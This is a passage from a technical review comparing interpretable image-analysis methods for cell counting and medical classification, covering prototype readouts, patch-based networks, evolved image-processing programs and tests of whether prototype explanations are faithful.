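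These small amounts at each location add up to a large one over a whole image. After the sigmoid, each of the 64 features lies between 0 and 1, so *d* can't exceed 64 and *S* can't fall below 0.0155. A cell prototype with a weight of 0.1 therefore adds at least 1.6 cells to an image of 1,024 locations, even if nothing in the image resembles it. At a moderate squared distance of 4, *S* is 0.22, and the same prototype adds 23 cells to an empty image.

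Something has to take these cells away again. The readout formula has no constant term, so the only way to give empty background a density of zero is for some prototypes to have negative weights. (Convolutions often include a constant, and a negative one could do part of the work, but it wouldn't stand for anything a user could see in the image.)

Take the four prototypes from the earlier table and an empty location with the feature vector (0.2, 0.5).

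| Prototype | Similarity | Weight | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cell A | 1.06 | 0.060 | 0.064 |
| Cell B | 1.58 | 0.050 | 0.079 |
| Background C | 4.61 | −0.020 | −0.092 |
| Background D | 1.93 | −0.025 | −0.048 |

The total is about 0.002, so the density map correctly shows this location as empty. But if 900 locations in an image are like this one, the cell prototypes add 128 cells across them and the background prototypes remove 126. These amounts have to match closely, because if the background contributions were 5% weaker, the count would rise by about six cells. If a biologist asked how many cells came from prototypes A and B, most of the number would come from empty parts of the image.

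This didn't matter much in ProtoPNet, because a classifier only compares scores. Each bird species has ten prototypes, so if every similarity is at least 0.1, every species gains at least one point and the order needn't change. Chen and colleagues could therefore discourage negative weights. They start the weights between a prototype and the other species at −0.5 and train them towards zero, because they don't want the network to identify a bird by ruling out other species. They also note that a program can remove prototypes that show background. A counter with the same similarity formula can't do either of these things, because it needs the background prototypes for subtraction.

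Subtraction can also make a single heatmap misleading. Suppose a cell prototype at (0.8, 0.5) has a weight of 0.1 and a debris prototype at (0.4, 0.5) has a weight of −0.1. Suppose also that an image contains a slightly unusual cell, with features (0.95, 0.8), and a speck of debris, with features (0.6, 0.5).

| Location | Similarity to cell prototype | Similarity to debris prototype | Density |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
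| Unusual cell | 2.29 | 1.27 | 0.10 |
| Debris | 3.26 | 3.26 | 0.00 |

The debris adds nothing to the count, because the debris prototype exactly cancels the cell prototype's response to it. But the debris is brighter than the real cell in the cell prototype's heatmap, so a user would conclude that the network counts debris, perhaps even that it gives debris more weight than cells. The heatmap can also fail to show when debris is counted. If the debris prototype responded less strongly in the next image, the network would start counting such specks, but the cell prototype's heatmap would look the same.

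A careful user could avoid this by multiplying all six or eight similarity maps by their weights and adding them up. The sum is correct at every location, but it is the same density map that CSRNet already provided. The prototypes were supposed to explain each value in that map, and when the weights have mixed signs, a user can't interpret each prototype's contribution separately.

### Contributions that can only add

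Two of CountXplain's creators, Mohammed and Tavanapong (2026), have since made this criticism themselves in *Proto4DME*, objecting that earlier prototype-based counting lets positive and negative contributions cancel. In their new network, every contribution is zero or positive. The density at a location is the sum of the prototypes' contributions there, and a stronger response from a prototype can only raise it.

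Now a bright spot in a prototype's contribution map means that the prototype added to the count there, and no other prototype can cancel that contribution. Summing a prototype's contributions over the image gives its share of the count. For example, a count of 140 might consist of 90 cells from one prototype, 35 from a second and 15 from a third. When the count is too high, the user can look for the prototype whose share is too large.

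Without subtraction, the network can give the debris in the last example zero density only if the cell prototype doesn't respond there. The earlier layers must therefore separate cells from debris before the readout, since the network can't subtract one prototype's response from another's. CountXplain's logarithmic similarity wouldn't work for this because it never reaches zero. A purely additive network needs responses that can fall to zero or very close to it.

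Background prototypes have no use in the sum, because they could only add density where there should be none. Users therefore lose the picture CountXplain gives of what the network recognises as background.

An additive readout could also reduce accuracy, because it is a restricted version of a readout whose weights can be positive or negative. The reduction may be small if training can adapt the responses to the restriction. But recovering CSRNet's readout from two prototypes required a negative weight, so that calculation does not show that an additive network will match its black box.

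Mohammed and Tavanapong also let training choose the number of prototypes. Proto4DME starts with a larger set and learns which prototypes to switch off, using Hard-Concrete gates. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies everything a prototype contributes. An ordinary sigmoid would never quite reach 0, so a Hard-Concrete gate stretches the sigmoid a little beyond both ends and then cuts off the excess. With the usual settings, a trained gate has the value

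gate = 1.2 × sigmoid(*a*) − 0.1, limited to between 0 and 1,

where *a* is a learned number. When *a* is 3, the gate is fully open at 1. At 0 it is half open, and at −3 it is exactly 0, so the prototype disappears from the calculation. During training, random noise opens and closes the gates, and a penalty on open gates shuts those that do little for accuracy. The explanation gets shorter without any change to the way the remaining prototypes work.

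A sparse additive network could still learn one prototype that covers every cell, which would explain very little. Mohammed and Tavanapong counter this with optimal transport, which ExPeRT uses to match the patches of two images. Here it distributes the true density in an image among the prototypes, each of which has a limited capacity.

Suppose an image has eight round cells and four elongated ones, and each of two prototypes can take up to eight cells. Each cost measures how poorly one kind of cell fits one prototype.

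| | Prototype P | Prototype Q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Round cell | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Elongated cell | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Without a limit, all twelve cells would go to P, because it fits both kinds better, at a total cost of 8 × 0.10 + 4 × 0.20 = 1.6. With the limit, four cells have to go to Q. Moving a round cell to Q adds 0.20 to the total and moving an elongated one adds only 0.05, so the lowest-cost plan assigns the round cells to P and the elongated ones to Q, for a total of 1.8. Training can then make Q a better match for elongated cells. Proto4DME uses a smoothed version of optimal transport, which allows a cell to be split between prototypes.

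This objective constrains the prototypes more than CountXplain's losses do. The diversity loss only keeps the prototype vectors apart, so a prototype can satisfy it without matching any cells. The prototype-to-feature loss uses one crowded location per image. Optimal transport uses all the labelled cells, including isolated and faint ones, and some prototype has to account for each. However, if nearly all the cells in an image look alike, a tight capacity limit would divide them among several prototypes even though a biologist would see no reason to separate them.

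It is harder to judge whether all this keeps the accuracy of a black box. The abstract of *Proto4DME* calls its MAE on MBM, ADI and DCC competitive, but gives no error figures and names no baselines. Published errors on DCC alone differ several times over, so "competitive" could cover a wide range of errors. Settling the matter would take a matched comparison with a black box on the same backbone, and another with a signed readout to isolate how making every contribution positive affects accuracy.

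## Which other transparent methods count objects, and how accurately?

A prototype layer explains only a network's last steps and leaves the backbone opaque. Some older methods had no backbone, and other methods limit how much of the image the backbone can use for each output. The published errors give a rough idea of how much these choices reduce accuracy.

### A weighted sum of hand-designed features

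The density estimator that Lempitsky and Zisserman published in 2010 starts with a SIFT descriptor at every pixel. This is a standard list of numbers that records how brightness changes in different directions around a point, here over an area about the size of a cell. A program sorts the descriptors from 20 spare images into clusters, which form the codebook, and assigns each pixel of a new image to one of them. Training gives every cluster *t* a weight *w*ₜ, which is the density of each pixel in that cluster. If *n*ₜ pixels fall in cluster *t*, then

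count = Σ *n*ₜ*w*ₜ.

In a 256 by 256 pixel image, 4,000 pixels might look like the middle of a cell and have a weight of 0.02 each, while 9,000 look like the edge of a cell and have a weight of 0.01 each. The rest are background with a weight of 0, so the count is 80 + 90 = 170.

Training sets the weights by comparing the predicted and true maps using the MESA distance, which is the largest difference between the two maps' totals over any rectangle in the image. This measure penalises density in the wrong part of the image more than scattered noise. For example, if the errors in a row of four pixels are +0.2, −0.2, +0.2 and −0.2, no stretch of the row is off by more than 0.2. If the errors are +0.2, +0.2, −0.2 and −0.2, the left half is off by 0.4. A comparison of individual pixels or of row totals would rate both rows the same.

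The same kind of weighted sum counted less accurately when Lempitsky and Zisserman trained it on each image's total count instead of dots marking the objects. A transparent model's poor result can therefore come from its training rather than from its simplicity.

Cohen and colleagues list results for the 2010 estimator and two deep networks on the synthetic VGG cells. The networks are FCRN-A, a density map network from 2016, and their own Count-ception, which counts in small windows. The table gives the MAE in cells. Each method had as many images for tuning as for training.

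| Method | 16 training images | 32 training images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear density estimator | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| FCRN-A | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Count-ception | 2.9 | 2.4 |

With 32 images, the readable linear model's error was 1.1 cells higher than the better deep network's, or about 0.6% of the average 174 cells per image. That difference wouldn't matter for many purposes. The linear model's error was also below the 4.1 cells that Zheng and colleagues reported for their separate counter on the VGG cells, though in a different test.

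But synthetic bacteria are close to the ideal case for a codebook, because a simulator draws them in much the same way. Real tissue varies in stain, focus and cell type, which a fixed descriptor can't adapt to. Cohen and colleagues report no result for the linear estimator on bone marrow or fat cells, so the loss of accuracy on real images could be much larger.

A person can follow every step of this method and display the patches in a cluster to see what its weight applies to. The whole calculation is harder to understand if the codebook is large. The weights can also be negative, so one texture may cancel another, as prototypes do in CountXplain.

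Better features can also make the model harder to interpret. To count pedestrians in surveillance video, Lempitsky and Zisserman replaced the codebook with five randomised decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests to a pixel, such as whether the brightness at some distance from it exceeds a threshold. The pixel ends at one leaf in each tree, and its density is the sum of the five leaves' weights. The readout is still linear, but a leaf defined by a series of tests is much harder for a person to understand than a picture of a cell's edge.

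### Counting in small windows

Count-ception uses a deep network to count the cells in a window of 32 by 32 pixels, based only on the pixels in that window. The window moves one pixel at a time, and a blank border around the image lets it slide past the edges. Every cell therefore falls in 32 × 32 = 1,024 windows, so the count for the image is the sum of all the window counts divided by 1,024.

The same arithmetic works on a single row of six pixels with a window three pixels long. Suppose there are cells at pixels 2 and 3. As the window slides from left to right, starting with only pixel 1 inside it, it contains

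0, 1, 2, 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0 cells.

These add up to 6, and 6 / 3 = 2 cells. If the network misreads one of the 2s as a 1, the sum is 5 and the count is 1.67. The count is off by a third of a cell, whereas it would be off by a whole cell if the windows didn't overlap.

Cohen and colleagues tested how much this averaging helps by training one network on overlapping windows and then using fewer of its outputs on the test images.

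| Step between windows (pixels) | Windows per cell | MAE on VGG cells |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,024 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 16 | 2.5 |
| 16 | 4 | 2.7 |
| 32 | 1 | 3.0 |

Sixteen windows per cell give nearly all the benefit. Neighbouring windows contain almost the same pixels, so the network probably makes the same mistakes in them, and averaging can't remove shared mistakes.

Count-ception's task is also easier to learn than a density map. With Gaussian bumps, a network has to predict a lower value the farther a cell lies from the centre of its view, whereas in Count-ception a cell adds 1 wherever it is in the window. When Cohen and colleagues added a penalty for errors in the image's total, the network overfit, learning incidental features of each training image that happened to give the right total.

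Errors were much higher on real cells than on synthetic ones. With 15 training images of bone marrow (MBM), Count-ception's MAE was 8.8 cells, or about 7% of the average count, compared with 21.3 for FCRN-A and 28.2 for always predicting the average count. With 50 training images of fat cells (ADI), Count-ception's MAE was 19.4 cells, or about 12%, compared with 33.5 for predicting the average. These were good results in 2017, but Zheng and colleagues have since reported errors of 1.4 cells on MBM and 8.4 on ADI with a network that also passes information between distant parts of the image.

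It is unclear whether the narrow view caused Count-ception's higher error, because the later networks differ from it in too many other ways. Cohen and colleagues came closest to testing this directly when they tried windows of 64 by 64 pixels. They found no improvement, but the larger window also meant fitting more parameters with the same few images.

A user can check each output, such as "this window contains three cells", whereas a density of 0.02 at one pixel can't be right or wrong by itself. The user also knows that nothing outside the window affected the count. But within the window, the network is as opaque as any other, so nobody can tell why it counted three cells and not two. The map also doesn't give exact positions, because each cell appears as a square 32 pixels wide that merges with its neighbours' squares.

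### Medical classifiers that add up patches

Networks that diagnose disease from images have used the same restriction, and their comparisons with black boxes are closer. The design comes from *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019). BagNet, the network it introduced, is a version of ResNet-50 in which each output depends only on one patch of the image, such as 33 by 33 pixels. BagNet scores every patch for every class and ignores how the patches are arranged. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, the correct class was among its top five answers for 87.6% of the images.

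Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, trained a BagNet to detect diabetic retinopathy. The network averages evidence from small patches, each covering about 0.4% of a 512-by-512-pixel photograph. A training penalty on the size of the evidence pushes most of it to zero, leaving a few suspicious spots. The network classified 90.6% of the test images correctly, which the researchers call comparable to a ResNet-50. Always answering "healthy" would score about 74%, because that share of the test images was healthy.

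The narrow view reduces accuracy more when the signs of disease are large. In *A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Medical Image Classification*, Djoumessi, Mensah and Berens (2025) trained both networks to grade two eye diseases. Each output of their ResNet-50 can depend on an area of 427 by 427 pixels.

| Network | Diabetic retinopathy (% correct) | Macular degeneration (% correct) |
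| --- | --- | --- |
| BagNet, patches of 33 × 33 | 85.9 | 74.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 85.7 | 78.2 |
| BagNet with attention | 86.0 | 76.8 |

On diabetic retinopathy, whose early signs are tiny, the two networks tied. On macular degeneration, the BagNet lost 3.7 percentage points, or about 190 of roughly 5,100 test images. The researchers suggest that a wider view helps with larger lesions. Adding attention, which lets locations exchange information, recovered more than half of the loss. But with attention, the network no longer guarantees that the evidence at a location comes only from that location's patch.

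A narrow view should suit the counting of small, separate cells, because a count is a sum over parts of the image, whereas a disease grade may depend on how the parts fit together. Large or tightly packed cells are harder to count this way. Fat cells, for example, vary so much in size that a window holding several small ones may not contain a whole large one.

SoftCAM (Djoumessi and Berens, 2025) is a more recent design that keeps the wide view and changes only the end of the network. An ordinary classifier averages the feature vectors from all locations and then weights the average to get a score for each class. SoftCAM weights the features at each location first, which produces a map of evidence for each class, and then averages each map to get the class's score. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly.

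| Network | Retinal photographs | Retinal scans | Chest X-rays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16 | 90.7 | 99.4 | 95.2 |
| VGG-16 with SoftCAM | 91.5 | 99.4 | 95.7 |
| VGG-16 with SoftCAM and sparsity penalty | 91.1 | 98.8 | 95.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 89.9 | 99.4 | 95.3 |
| ResNet-50 with SoftCAM | 89.9 | 99.4 | 94.2 |
| ResNet-50 with SoftCAM and sparsity penalty | 89.5 | 99.6 | 94.1 |

Without the penalty, the two ResNet-50 networks can compute exactly the same scores, because the classifier is a single linear layer and the order of weighting and averaging makes no difference. Take weights of 2 and −1 and two locations with features (3, 1) and (1, 3). Averaging first gives (2, 2) and a score of 2. Weighting first gives 5 and −1, which also average 2. The gap of 1.1 points on chest X-rays must therefore come from chance or small details in training, and it indicates how much the results of two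 equivalent networks can differ.

VGG-16 ends with several layers that have nonlinear steps between them, so the order matters there and the tie is a real finding. The sparsity penalty is also a real constraint, but the losses in the table are small partly because Djoumessi and Berens chose the strongest penalty that didn't noticeably lower performance on the validation images.

With SoftCAM, a person can see how the evidence at each location adds up to the answer, but not which pixels produced that evidence, because each location still depends on a large part of the image. This gives classifiers roughly the transparency that density map networks had from the start. CSRNet, for example, weights the features at every location and adds up the results.

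### Programs that a person can read

Biologists often count cells with a chain of named steps, such as blurring an image, keeping the bright pixels and splitting objects that touch. Cohen and colleagues used CellProfiler, a widely used tool for building such chains, as a baseline. On the VGG cells, its MAE was 7.9, about three times that of Count-ception. On bone marrow, a single chain had an error of 19.8 cells. The error fell to 12.8 when the researchers adjusted one setting to suit images with different colours. That was about the same as the error of Count-ception trained on five images (12.6) and well below that of FCRN-A trained on fifteen.

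The quality of such a program depends heavily on who builds it and for which images. Lempitsky and Zisserman tested another program, designed for fluorescent cells, on their synthetic images of bacteria. It was off by 16.2 cells on average, even though they tuned its threshold on the test images.

Kartezio uses a search, rather than a human designer, to build image-processing programs. Cortacero, McKenzie and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary design of explainable algorithms for biomedical image segmentation*, gave it a library of 42 standard functions, which it combines into programs of up to 30 steps. A string of whole numbers encodes each program, specifying the function, settings and earlier results used in each step. In every round, Kartezio makes five randomly altered copies of the best program so far, runs them on the training images and compares their output with hand-drawn outlines.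 The best program goes on to the next round. After 20,000 rounds, the search has tried about 100,000 altered programs.

A person chooses the first and last steps, which don't evolve. The last step is usually a watershed, which separates touching cells by treating the image as a landscape and flooding it from a marker in each cell until the pools meet. Steps that don't feed into the result drop out, so the final program can be short. One program for the nuclei of melanoma cells has four functions before the watershed, and it processes a 512-by-512-pixel image in a hundredth of a second on a laptop.

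Another program outlines whole tumours in stained tissue, using steps a person can follow. It subtracts the image's hue from its colour saturation, which removes the immune cells. It blurs the result, then applies a filter that responds to edges and another that picks out dark details. Separately, it marks the area of interest by brightness, and it keeps only the areas selected by both branches. Finally, it fills the holes and smooths the outline. A pathologist can display the image after each step to find the one that went wrong.

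Cortacero and colleagues compared Kartezio with deep networks on 11 test images of cultured neurons. The score is the number of correctly outlined cells divided by the total of correct, missed and falsely detected cells. An outline counts as correct if it overlaps the true one enough. Kartezio's best program scored 0.89, and Cellpose, a deep network trained on 89 images, scored 0.91. On average, Kartezio needed six training images to match Mask R-CNN and three to match StarDist, two other deep networks trained on the same 89 images.

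The 0.89 is the best result from many runs, so a lab that runs the search once would probably get a lower score. The average scores against Mask R-CNN and StarDist are better evidence, and suggest that a library of proven functions can make up for a shortage of labelled images. In a second test, on melanoma nuclei, Kartezio clearly beat a general version of Cellpose, which scored 0.605. But the test favoured Kartezio because it had trained on 12 images from the same collection and Cellpose hadn't.

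These scores do not measure count error. On an image with 100 cells, a program that finds 94 and adds 6 false ones scores 0.89, and its count is exactly right. A program that finds 89 and adds none also scores 0.89, but its count is 11 too low. Kartezio may count as well as a deep network, but we would need to compare their MAEs to find out.

Training on few images also risks overfitting, even when the resulting program is readable. On one set of immune cells, Kartezio trained on five images with 45 cells in total. Its programs scored 0.98 on those images and 0.83 on new ones, under a stricter rule for overlap. However, a person has a better chance of noticing a step that makes no sense in a readable program than in a black-box network.

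Making these methods more accurate can make them harder to read. On the tumour images, single programs scored 0.85 on average and 0.89 at best on a measure of overlap between the predicted and true areas. Averaging the output of 100 programs raised this to 0.90. A person could read any one of them, but hardly all 100 for each image. Cortacero and colleagues warn that even a single program may be hard to understand if it has many steps.

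Kartezio's main practical advantage has shrunk since 2023, because a lab with few labelled images can now use a pretrained tool such as CellPoseSAM instead. Readable programs have also become easier to make, since language models can write image-analysis code from an expert's description, as Cortacero and colleagues pointed out in 2023. A biologist could read and correct this code just like an evolved program, but would still have to measure its count error on their own images.

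## Do built-in explanations show what the network really did?

Someone reading a Kartezio program sees the calculation itself, but someone using a prototype network sees pictures in place of the vectors it compares. If those pictures misrepresent what the network compared, matching a black-box network's accuracy shows only that adding the pictures didn't make the counts less accurate, not that the network became interpretable without losing accuracy.

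CountXplain's explanation of a count rests on two claims. The first is that the density at a location is the weighted sum of the similarities there, which is true by construction. The second is that a location with a high similarity looks like the training patch shown to the user, but the design doesn't guarantee this.

Mohammed and Tavanapong promise "faithful explanations by construction" for Proto4DME, but the construction covers only the arithmetic of the additive readout. Whether a large contribution from a prototype means that the network found something like the displayed cell depends on the backbone, which the readout doesn't change.

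### How much of the image one similarity depends on

Each location in CountXplain's grid represents an 8-by-8-pixel square, but the feature vector there depends on a much larger area, called its receptive field. The layers of CSRNet determine the width of this field. Each three-by-three filter adds two steps to that width, and each pooling layer adds one. A step is one pixel at first and doubles after each pooling layer. In the back end, the filters have a dilation rate of 2, which doubles their step again.

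| Layers | Pixels each layer adds | Width afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 convolutions | 2 | 5 |
| Pooling | 1 | 6 |
| 2 convolutions | 4 | 14 |
| Pooling | 2 | 16 |
| 3 convolutions | 8 | 40 |
| Pooling | 4 | 44 |
| 3 convolutions | 16 | 92 |
| 6 dilated convolutions | 32 | 284 |

CountXplain resizes its images to 256 by 256 pixels, so a feature vector near the middle can depend on every pixel, and one in a corner can depend on about a third of them.

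Pixels at the edge of a receptive field usually matter less than pixels near the centre. Two stacked filters, each three pixels wide, cover five pixels, which have 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 routes to the output. If all of CSRNet's weights were equal, about 95% of the routes would start within 68 pixels of the centre in each direction, which is still a strip 136 pixels wide, more than half the width of the image. Trained weights aren't equal, so the area that matters could be smaller or larger. A developer could measure it by altering pixels at increasing distances from the centre and recording how much the vector changes.

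A network can reasonably use the surroundings, which may help it identify whether a faint blob is a cell, but the display leaves them out. For example, if a prototype's picture shows a round nucleus from a crowded part of an image, the vector behind it may encode the round nucleus, the crowding or both, but the user sees only the nucleus. CountXplain's training makes this ambiguity more likely because it pulls the cell prototypes towards the densest location in each image.

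There is also more than one way to draw the picture. ProtoPNet enlarges the similarity map to the size of the image and highlights the brightest area. Schlinge and colleagues object that this assumes each location in the grid still corresponds to the same place in the image. They instead use Prototypical Relevance Propagation, which passes the similarity score back through the network to the pixels, much like the method behind the leaf-counting heatmaps. They chose it partly because of a comparison by Xu-Darme and colleagues, who had criticised ProtoPNet's way of displaying prototypes. A developer can switch between the two methods without changing the model's output, so the picture is post-hoc even when the explanation is called built-in.

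Schlinge and colleagues test whether a picture covers everything relevant to a prototype. They draw a box around the most relevant 5% of pixels, add mild random noise everywhere outside it, and run the network again. If the box contains everything relevant, the similarity to the prototype should hardly change. A fall from 3.0 to 2.4, for example, is a change of 20%. They also draw a new box for the noisy image, divide the overlap of the two boxes by their combined area, and subtract the result from 1. If a box of 40 by 40 pixels moves 10 pixels sideways, the overlap is 1,200 pixels and the combined area is 2,000, so the score is 0.4.

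A poor score on this test is strong evidence that the picture leaves something out, but a good score is weaker evidence that the picture is complete, because mild noise leaves the surroundings recognisable. A network that raises its density estimate in crowded areas could still detect the crowd through the noise.

### When a match doesn't look like one

Two vectors can also be close together when the patches behind them look different. CountXplain's sigmoid can cause this by itself because it almost removes the differences among strong responses. It turns backbone sums of 3 and 6 into 0.95 and 1.00, which the prototype layer treats as nearly the same, while it turns 0 and 3 into 0.50 and 0.95.

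Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), in *This looks like what?*, reviewed 53 papers on part-prototype models, the family that began with ProtoPNet. One open problem they list is that users can't tell from a match whether the network compared colour, shape or texture. They reproduce an example in which a prototype-based decision tree gave similarity scores of 0.960 to 0.993 to pairs of bird patches that may well look different to a person. In medical applications, they also found prototypes that had nothing to do with the task and pictures that didn't line up with the part of the image that produced the match.

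The best-known experiments on this problem come from Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* They argue that ProtoPNet is interpretable only if patches the network rates as similar also look similar to a person, and vice versa. They trained it on the usual 200 bird species with three backbones and found failures in both directions.

In one experiment, researchers took a photograph in which a bird's head matched a head prototype and searched for noise that would move the match elsewhere. They let each pixel value change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is too little for a person to notice. The search took 40 small steps, each raising the similarity to the prototype at the new location and lowering it at the old one. Afterwards, the network matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity than before, and still named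 the right species.

They repeated this on 200 photographs for each of two backbones, trying to move each of the five best-matching prototypes. At least one moved in 99.5% of the photographs with ResNet-18 and in 93.0% with ResNet-34. Counting any one of five as a success is generous, but these rates are still high.

The similarity scores in this experiment correctly reported the network's calculation, which did find a close match at the stomach. The mistake was to infer that the patches look alike because their vectors are close. Few people will attack a cell counter with crafted noise, so the experiment shows that this inference can fail, but not how often it fails on ordinary images.

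Hoffmann and colleagues' other experiment is closer to what happens in a lab. They picked 100 of the 200 species at random and saved all the training photographs of those species as heavily compressed JPEGs, as could happen when a dataset combines several sources. They then tested the networks on photographs compressed in the same pattern and on the uncompressed originals. The table gives the percentage of photographs each network classified correctly.

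| Backbone | Same compression as in training | Originals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 80.2 | 44.8 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1 | 46.1 |
| VGG-19 | 81.1 | 49.6 |

The networks had learned to use compression as a clue to the species. Accuracy was the same for both halves at first and didn't change for the untouched species, but the networks recognised only 9 to 18% of the birds whose photographs had lost their compression. Similarities to the best-matching prototypes also fell sharply, although the two versions of each photograph look almost the same to a person. The explanations had shown only heads, wings and breasts, and nothing in them indicated that compression mattered.

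A counting network could pick up the same kind of clue. Suppose most of the crowded training images come from a lab that saves JPEG files and most of the sparse ones from a lab that doesn't. The network could learn to predict a higher density wherever it detects compression. Its prototypes would still look like cells, and a biologist could approve them without knowing that the counts would fall if the first lab changed its file format.

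### Repairs and what they cost

Hoffmann and colleagues call for caution with prototypes rather than rejecting them, and they tried a remedy for each failure. To counter the noise, they used adversarial training, which adds harmful noise to the training images so that the network learns to resist it.

| Network | Correct on ordinary photographs (%) | Photographs in which a prototype moved (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
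| ResNet-18, standard training | 75.8 | 99.5 |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 56.3 | 34.0 |
| ResNet-34, standard training | 79.6 | 93.0 |
| ResNet-34, adversarial training | 58.8 | 27.0 |

The matches became much more stable, but accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points. ProtoPNet had nearly avoided a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, and requiring stable matches brought it back. Interpretability doesn't account for all of the loss, however, because adversarial training usually makes black boxes less accurate too. Separating the two effects would require a comparison with a black box that has the same backbone and adversarial training.

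Hoffmann and colleagues tried to fix the compression problem by compressing each training image with a probability of one half, whatever its species. This made the similarities less erratic but didn't fully solve the problem. They write that both remedies reduce accuracy, but their figures show a clear loss only for adversarial training. With random compression, the three networks classified 76.3%, 77.7% and 76.3% of the original photographs correctly, compared with 75.8%, 79.6% and 76.4% after standard training. One network lost about two percentage points and the other two hardly changed. The 80 to 82% in the earlier table isn't a fair baseline, because those networks had a clue that ordinary photographs don't provide.

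The problem therefore seems easy to fix when the developer knows which irrelevant changes to expect, and hard to fix when the network has to resist the worst possible one. For a cell counter, the expected changes include focus, brightness, stain strength and file format, all of which a program can imitate during training. Mohammed and colleagues used no such augmentation for CountXplain, so its prototype layer was not trained to treat a slightly brighter cell as the same kind of cell.

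PIPNet's training applies this lesson. It makes two altered versions of each image and penalizes the network when the same patch matches different prototypes in the two. Schlinge and colleagues compare networks on this kind of stability by making several changes to an image at once. They raise its brightness, contrast and saturation by 12.5%, shift its hue, add noise, compress it lightly and blur it a little. They then record how much each prototype's similarity and rank change. A lab could run the same test on a counting model and also measure how much the count changes.

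Putting the prototype layer on a backbone with a narrow view would address doubts about the surroundings. If each vector depends on only 33 by 33 pixels, as in BagNet, a patch of that size shows everything that could have influenced the vector. The narrow view might reduce accuracy, as it did for BagNet on macular degeneration.

Some repairs change only how the explanation is displayed. A network can show several training patches for each prototype (CountXplain shows three) so that the user can look for what they have in common. Elhadri and colleagues find this helpful but note that the user still has to guess which concept the network is comparing. They also describe LucidPPN, which shows how much of a match comes from colour but doesn't separate shape from texture.

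### How many prototypes it takes to fix the answer

The arithmetic fully explains the output only if the user sees all of it. ProtoPNet usually displays only a few of the best matches. In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) asked whether those matches are enough to determine the output.

They illustrate the problem with a network that uses five prototypes to tell emperor penguins from royal penguins. In one photograph, the similarity scores are 8 for the royal beak, 2 for the royal crest, 3 for the emperor's yellow neck patch, 1 for the emperor's beak and 1 for the black-and-white body. After weighting, the totals are 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network answers "royal". If the display shows only the best match, the reader learns only that the royal beak scored 8 and that nothing else scored higher.

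That sentence would also be true of a photograph in which the emperor's beak scored 6 and its neck patch 7. The scores would then be 137 for emperor and 115 for royal. The network would give the opposite answer with the same explanation, so the top match, though real, did not determine the answer by itself.

A formal explanation lists enough similarities to rule this out. The method adds prototypes in order of similarity and, after each one, works out the least favourable values the remaining ones could have. In the penguin example, two prototypes are enough. If the royal beak scores 8 and the neck patch 3, the other three can score at most 3. The worst case for "royal" is that the emperor's beak and the shared body score 3 and the royal crest scores 0. With the network's weights, that gives 81 for emperor and 95 for royal, so the answer can't change.

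Real networks need many more prototypes. Soria and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on each of seven image collections, starting with ten prototypes per class. The average number needed was 9 for handwritten digits, 25 for cars, 239 for birds and 897 for CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The average was below ten only for the digits. They conclude that nearly all of ProtoPNet's original explanations are misleading in this sense. Explanations needed an average of 352 prototypes for birds the network misidentified and 217 for birds it identified correctly, so a long explanation may be a sign of error.

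These numbers are somewhat pessimistic because the guarantee covers every combination of similarities within the bounds, including ones that no photograph would produce. Fewer prototypes may be enough in practice, but a display of the top few would have to be much better than the guarantee suggests before a user could rely on it alone.

The design of the network makes a large difference. *Beyond L₂* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to other kinds of prototype network and applied it to five of them on the bird photographs.

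| Network | Correct (%) | Prototypes needed, on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ProtoPNet | 83.9 | 314 |
| ProtoPNet with Gaussian prototypes | 81.4 | 95 |
| ProtoPool | 82.5 | 67 |
| TesNet, which compares the directions of vectors | 86.8 | 58 |
| PIPNet | 82.7 | 18 |

PIPNet needs the fewest prototypes for a formal explanation, which Soria and colleagues attribute to its readout, where most weights are zero and none are negative. Shorter explanations weren't associated with lower accuracy among these five networks. TesNet, the most accurate, needed fewer than a fifth as many prototypes as ProtoPNet. Part of the variation arises because the networks differ in how many prototypes they have, with ProtoPool having far fewer in total. A formal explanation can also be short even if the matches look wrong to a person.

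For a counting model, the display mostly leaves out locations. CountXplain has only six or eight prototypes, so a display can include them all, but each has a similarity at 1,024 locations. Suppose a cell prototype has a weight of 0.05 and the user sees boxes around the ten locations with the highest similarity, all at least 2. The similarities at the other 1,014 locations could lie anywhere between 0.0155, the lowest possible value, and 2. Together they could add anywhere from 0.8 to 101 cells, so the user can infer almost nothing about the count from the boxes.

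A partial display of contributions is more informative when none of them can be negative. If the reported count is 140 and the displayed contributions add up to 130, the hidden ones add up to 10. With weights of both signs, the hidden contributions could be 200 cells added and 190 subtracted. This is an advantage of Proto4DME over CountXplain, whatever the prototypes look like.

### Erasing a cell

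Counting allows a more direct test of an explanation's meaning than classification does, because the correct effect of removing an object is known. In a test image with 50 labelled cells, a tester can paint over one cell with background from the same image and run the network again. The total density around that spot should fall by about 1, the similarity to a cell prototype should fall there too, and the count should drop to about 49. Different departures from these results point to different faults.

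| Result of erasing one cell | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- |
| Local density, similarity and count all fall, the last by about 1 | The match depended on the cell |
| The count falls by about 1, but the similarity to every cell prototype hardly changes | The network registers the cell in a way that the cell heatmaps don't show |
| The similarity falls, but the count hardly changes | Other contributions make up for the lost match |
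| The density also changes far from the cell | The network uses surroundings that the display leaves out |

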